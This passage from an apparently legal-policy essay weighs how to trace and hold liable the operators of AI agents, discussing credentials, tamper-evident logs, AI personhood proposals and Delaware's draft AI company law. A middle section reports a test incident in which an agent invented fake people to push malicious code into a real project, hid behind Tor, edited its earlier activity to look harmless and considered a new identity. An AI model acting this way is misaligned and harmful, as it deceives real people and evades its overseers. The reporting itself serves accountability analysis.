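3. When the agent opens a blog, the blog's host uses a matching public key to check that the credential is genuine and that the company has not cancelled it.
4. The host stores the identifier with every post.
5. After the bribery post, the rival gets the identifier from the host, and a court orders the rental company to say whose it is.

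A sealed record of the operator's name protects a whistleblower better than a public label such as X's "Automated by", because readers never need to see the name. It also gives the court something reliable to unseal.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to prove what the operator allowed. One digital token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third sets out what the user has authorised the agent to do. A campaign could use the third token to let its agent draft posts but not publish them. Restricting the agent to publishing true statements would be much harder, because no blog host can check truth automatically. If the campaign allowed publication, the token would prove that the campaign took the risk of publishing a false statement, but not that it intended to publish one.

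Activity logs are better evidence of what the operator wanted. A log can record and timestamp every instruction, tool use and change to the agent's personality file. A complete log of MJ Rathbun's file would have shown whether the operator or the agent added "Don't stand down", and when. But an agent's log may contain its owner's medical questions and private letters, so a court should give the target of the speech only the relevant parts.

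If only the operator keeps the log, the operator can rewrite it. As a safeguard, each entry can include a short code calculated from the previous entry. Changing an old entry changes its code, which no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The operator could still recalculate all the codes, so somebody else has to hold a copy of the latest one. Even this can't prove that the operator recorded everything.

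An operator can get around a credential requirement by stealing a credential, paying a stranger to register for one, or finding an issuer that barely checks applicants. Someone who runs a model at home needs a credential only if websites require one. Even then, the agent can pose as a human user, who needs no credential. Websites could stop that by making everybody prove they are human, but they would then be asking millions of people for proof to catch a few agents.

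### A safety test that reached real people

In July 2026 an AI agent created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, but this time the organisation running the agent came forward. It was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that were outside the test's intended scope and directed at real people and organisations. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

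In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

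The maintainer would have had great difficulty tracing those accounts to a British government laboratory from GitHub alone. The agent had used Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions, though nobody had asked it to hide. AISI discovered the activity because its security monitoring detected the Tor traffic on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and went through the transcripts. AISI then worked with GitHub to notify the users whom the agent had contacted, so they didn't need a subpoena to find out who was behind the accounts. It published its findings a week after the alert.

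AISI reported that nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. MJ Rathbun's operator offered much the same defence, but AISI also listed its own mistakes. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It hadn't told them to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). Nobody was watching the runs live, and in some of them a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. The launderer described by Rubel and colleagues withholds this kind of explanation. AISI's claim that it had surfaced the behaviour in "a controlled evaluation" was less convincing, because the main problem was a lack of control.

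Anthropic's first response focused on the testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the company as saying the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about evaluating capable agents safely. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) pointed out that the model "had been deliberately given internet access". Both statements were fair, but neither explained why a model Anthropic had trained would invent people to deceive a stranger.

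In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs, and examined what those actions reveal about the model. AISI (2026) published its own study of the model's behaviour the same day, while maintaining that a test environment must prevent harm however a model behaves. AISI was answering for having left the connection open, and Anthropic for having built a model that used it to deceive people.

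The follow-up research also shows why investigators should give more weight to the log of what an agent did than to its stated reasons. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. An operator could quote such reasoning from a log and say that the agent thought it was playing a game.

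### Thin and thick identity

One of the agents in AISI's test left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Several agents could therefore share an account, and an agent could also have more than one. AISI could take responsibility without working out which agent had used which account, because all the agents were its own.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identity ties every act by an AI to a human principal. Thick identity tells the agents themselves apart by dividing AI systems into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals, so that the law could penalise the particular agent that misbehaved.

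They argue that thin identity isn't enough because a principal may be dead, abroad or unable to pay, or may have taken every reasonable precaution. If a Walmart employee commits a murder, the law needs to be able to punish the employee as well as the company. Similarly, they think the law will need to influence AI agents directly. This doesn't require the agents to be conscious, because an agent that needs money and computing power to reach its goal has a reason to avoid fines.

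A penalty can deter an AI agent only if it falls on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment won't deter Betty. If each twin is equally happy whichever of them succeeds, punishing one won't deter either. It is much harder to know which case applies to an AI agent, because it can copy itself, hand work to other companies' models and delete the copies afterwards.

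A person falsely accused by an agent mostly needs thin identity. The mayor's rival, for example, wants a correction, and perhaps money, from whoever started the agent. It makes little difference to her whether one copy of the model wrote the post or 17 did. Thick identity would matter more if no person could reasonably have prevented the accusation, or if the operator had died and left the agent running.

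### The Algorithmic Corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name.

The owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key authorising it to act for the A-corp. The manager could then issue more limited tokens to other AIs, such as one that lets an AI spend up to $100. Every act would carry a signature that others could check against a public registry, much as a web browser checks that a bank's website is genuine. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the signatures back to the manager's key, the A-corp and its owner.

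The law would treat anything signed with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act, so it couldn't escape liability by arguing that one of its AIs had exceeded its authority. Ludwig explains that a human principal, by contrast, can disown a spokesperson who goes too far. The people the A-corp dealt with wouldn't normally learn its owner's name. Arbel and colleagues compare this to paying by credit card, where the shop checks the card but only the bank knows who holds it, unless a court orders the bank to reveal the name.

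They expect thick identity to develop by itself. An AI manager that hands its key to an AI with different goals may lose the A-corp's money, so it has a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly will run out of money and close. Those that survive should behave like single agents with consistent goals, and having to pay damages would give them a reason to be careful.

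This reasoning is weaker for a political attack than for a business that hopes to trade for years. If an A-corp's only goal is to defeat a candidate in November, it can spend all its assets by election day, and damages awarded to the candidate two years later would not affect that goal. Its owner might still be liable for directing the attack, but the threat of losing assets would not have restrained the agent.

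Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough. A bank can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but the victim of a deepfake has no such choice. Some agents will show false credentials, and some businesses, including some platforms that host AI-generated content, will prefer not to know who is behind an agent. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law should eventually require agents to register before acting in public, and require businesses and platforms to check that they have.

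### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware, the legal home of more than two million companies, may test a similar idea. A state committee proposed the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, in June 2026, and Spotlight Delaware reports that legislators are likely to introduce the bill in 2027. An AI agent would manage the AIC, which would have a single owner. AICs would operate only in a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which officials can exempt participants from some state rules. The draft, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), includes several safeguards:

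- **Capital.** The AIC's assets must exceed its debts, including possible future ones, plus a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State. It must hold at least that minimum in cash or similar assets. If the minimum were $100,000 and the AIC owed $40,000, it would need more than $140,000 in assets.
- **Logging.** The AI agent must document every action it takes in a signed record. The owner must keep the trial's records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox and show them to officials on request.
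- **Disclosure.** Before dealing with a customer or supplier, the AIC must give its owner's name and contact details. It must also explain that the test is temporary, that the state doesn't endorse it, that the owner has some protection from liability and how to complain.
- **Suspension.** An official can suspend the owner's participation immediately and order the AIC to dissolve if there are reasonable grounds to suspect, for example, a crime or a deceptive practice. The owner must swear that it is able to shut the agent down.
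- **Time limits.** Each test can last up to 24 months, and the sandbox closes 30 months after it begins. The whole law expires 36 months after enactment unless legislators extend it.

These safeguards are designed mainly for business partners. Under the draft, an AIC may test its services only with "counterparties", organisations that do business with it. Suppose a consultancy sets up an AIC to run online campaigns, and the mayoral campaign hires it. The campaign would receive all the disclosures, but the rival would receive none, because she isn't a customer and the draft doesn't require the AIC to put its name on what it posts.

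If she did learn the AIC's name, she could sue it through its registered agent, who accepts legal papers for it in Delaware. If she couldn't reach the registered agent, she could deliver the papers to the Secretary of State. The public record would also name the AIC's owner, but that would be another company because only an organisation can apply to the sandbox. Delaware doesn't require ordinary limited liability companies to name their owners publicly. Officials would have the name of a human contact from the application, but applications are confidential.

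The logging rule has a weakness too, because the agent writes the log. AISI's agent edited its own public activity once people became suspicious. Delaware could require a copy of the log that neither the agent nor its owner can change.

One clause in the draft presumes that an AIC knows any fact its agent holds or can work out from its training and abilities, and that the agent intends the foreseeable results of its acts. Ayres and Balkin proposed a similar presumption about intent. The clause could help the rival considerably because it would make it harder for an AIC to plead ignorance, though a public figure might still have to prove actual malice.

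John Nay, chief executive of the AI compliance software firm Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, promoted the AIC in a Fortune article, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). They write that Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership developing the framework. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that admits applicants. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* warns readers that the article is a proposal by the official who would run the scheme and the founder of a firm that helped design it.

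John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer, was the draft's principal author. The state has a financial interest, because company taxes and fees bring in about a third of its revenue and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. People harmed by companies' agents seem to have had no comparable role in developing the proposal, though none of this makes it wrong.

### Argentina and Missouri

A draft company law in Argentina would also allow companies run by AI. Delaware's version would be temporary and open only to applicants a committee had approved. A general company law has no such limits unless legislators add them, so rules on capital and on naming the owner would matter even more.

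Bills introduced for Missouri's 2026 legislative session would create an "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", which would declare that AI systems are not sentient and deny them any form of legal personhood. An AI couldn't own property or serve as a company's director or manager, and its owner or user would be responsible for the harm it caused. Idaho and Utah already have laws against AI personhood.

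The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. Under Delaware's plan, an AI would only manage the company, and the company would be the legal person that could be sued. Missouri's bills would bar an AI from managing a company but, more importantly, they would make a person or an ordinary company responsible. That would keep "the bot did it" from becoming an officially accepted excuse, as Schiavi fears, but it wouldn't help anyone find an operator who stays anonymous.

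### Someone to sue, or a shield?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that giving an autonomous system a legal form creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". If the United States doesn't offer such a form, they expect agents to do business from abroad or through anonymous networks that no court can reach. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee that studied the plan, told Spotlight Delaware that agents are already making transactions for which no one is clearly accountable.

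But the law already provides someone to sue whenever the operator is known. The *Restatement* treats a program as its user's instrument, and no new kind of company was needed to make Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake. Delaware's draft would weaken that rule. If an AIC had enough capital when it acted, a plaintiff couldn't hold the owner liable solely because the AIC was the owner's instrument. Zeberkiewicz said one aim is to protect owners from liability for what the AI does.

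Whether an AIC helps a victim therefore depends on who would otherwise have run the agent. Suppose a court awards the mayor's rival $400,000 for the bribery story, and the AIC that posted it has $100,000. Suppose also that the AIC's owner would have been liable for the whole award if the owner had run the agent directly.

| Who is behind the agent | What the rival could collect without an AIC | What she could collect with one |
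|---|---|---|
| A consultancy with plenty of money | $400,000 | $100,000, unless the owner loses its protection |
| A consultancy with no other money | Little or nothing | Up to $100,000 |
| Someone nobody can find | Nothing | Nothing, because this person is unlikely to register |

The AIC improves only the second case and makes the first worse. The AIC's supporters draw their best argument from the third case.

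The owner's protection has exceptions. An owner is liable if it uses the AIC for fraud or for a "willful violation of law", which is broader than it sounds because the draft includes conduct that the owner *should* have known was of a prohibited kind. An owner is also liable if it lets the AIC do business that the owner should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. Owners remain responsible for their own conduct too, so the rival could still sue the consultancy for letting an agent publish accusations that nobody had read. But she would have to prove that the consultancy did something wrong, whereas she could collect from the AIC once she had won against it.

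Another part of the draft could undo much of the protection. An owner must keep adding money so that the AIC's assets exceed its debts, and creditors can enforce this duty. Read literally, this duty would require the consultancy to put more money into the AIC after a $400,000 award. But the draft also provides that an owner isn't liable for the AIC's debts merely because it is the owner. Legislators should settle which rule prevails before a victim has to ask a court to decide.

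Arbel and colleagues would also give A-corps limited liability by default. They argue that making owners pay for harm they could not reasonably have prevented doesn't make anyone more careful, and that limited liability would encourage people to register. They would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed, and courts could still hold owners liable if their A-corp had too little money or existed to hide a fraud.

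The first reason leaves out compensation. A person falsely accused can lose a job or an election even if nobody could have prevented the accusation, and it seems fairer for the cost to fall on whoever chose to use the agent and hoped to gain from it. The second reason is better, at least while registration is voluntary, but operators don't need a reward for registering once it is compulsory. Legislators could then keep the registry, the logs and the minimum capital, require insurance for larger claims, and leave the owner liable for the rest.

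An AIC would also give the people behind a harmful statement one more party to blame. The campaign could say it only hired a service, and the consultancy could say the AIC is a separate company. California's AB 316 would not stop either argument, because neither depends on the AI having acted autonomously.
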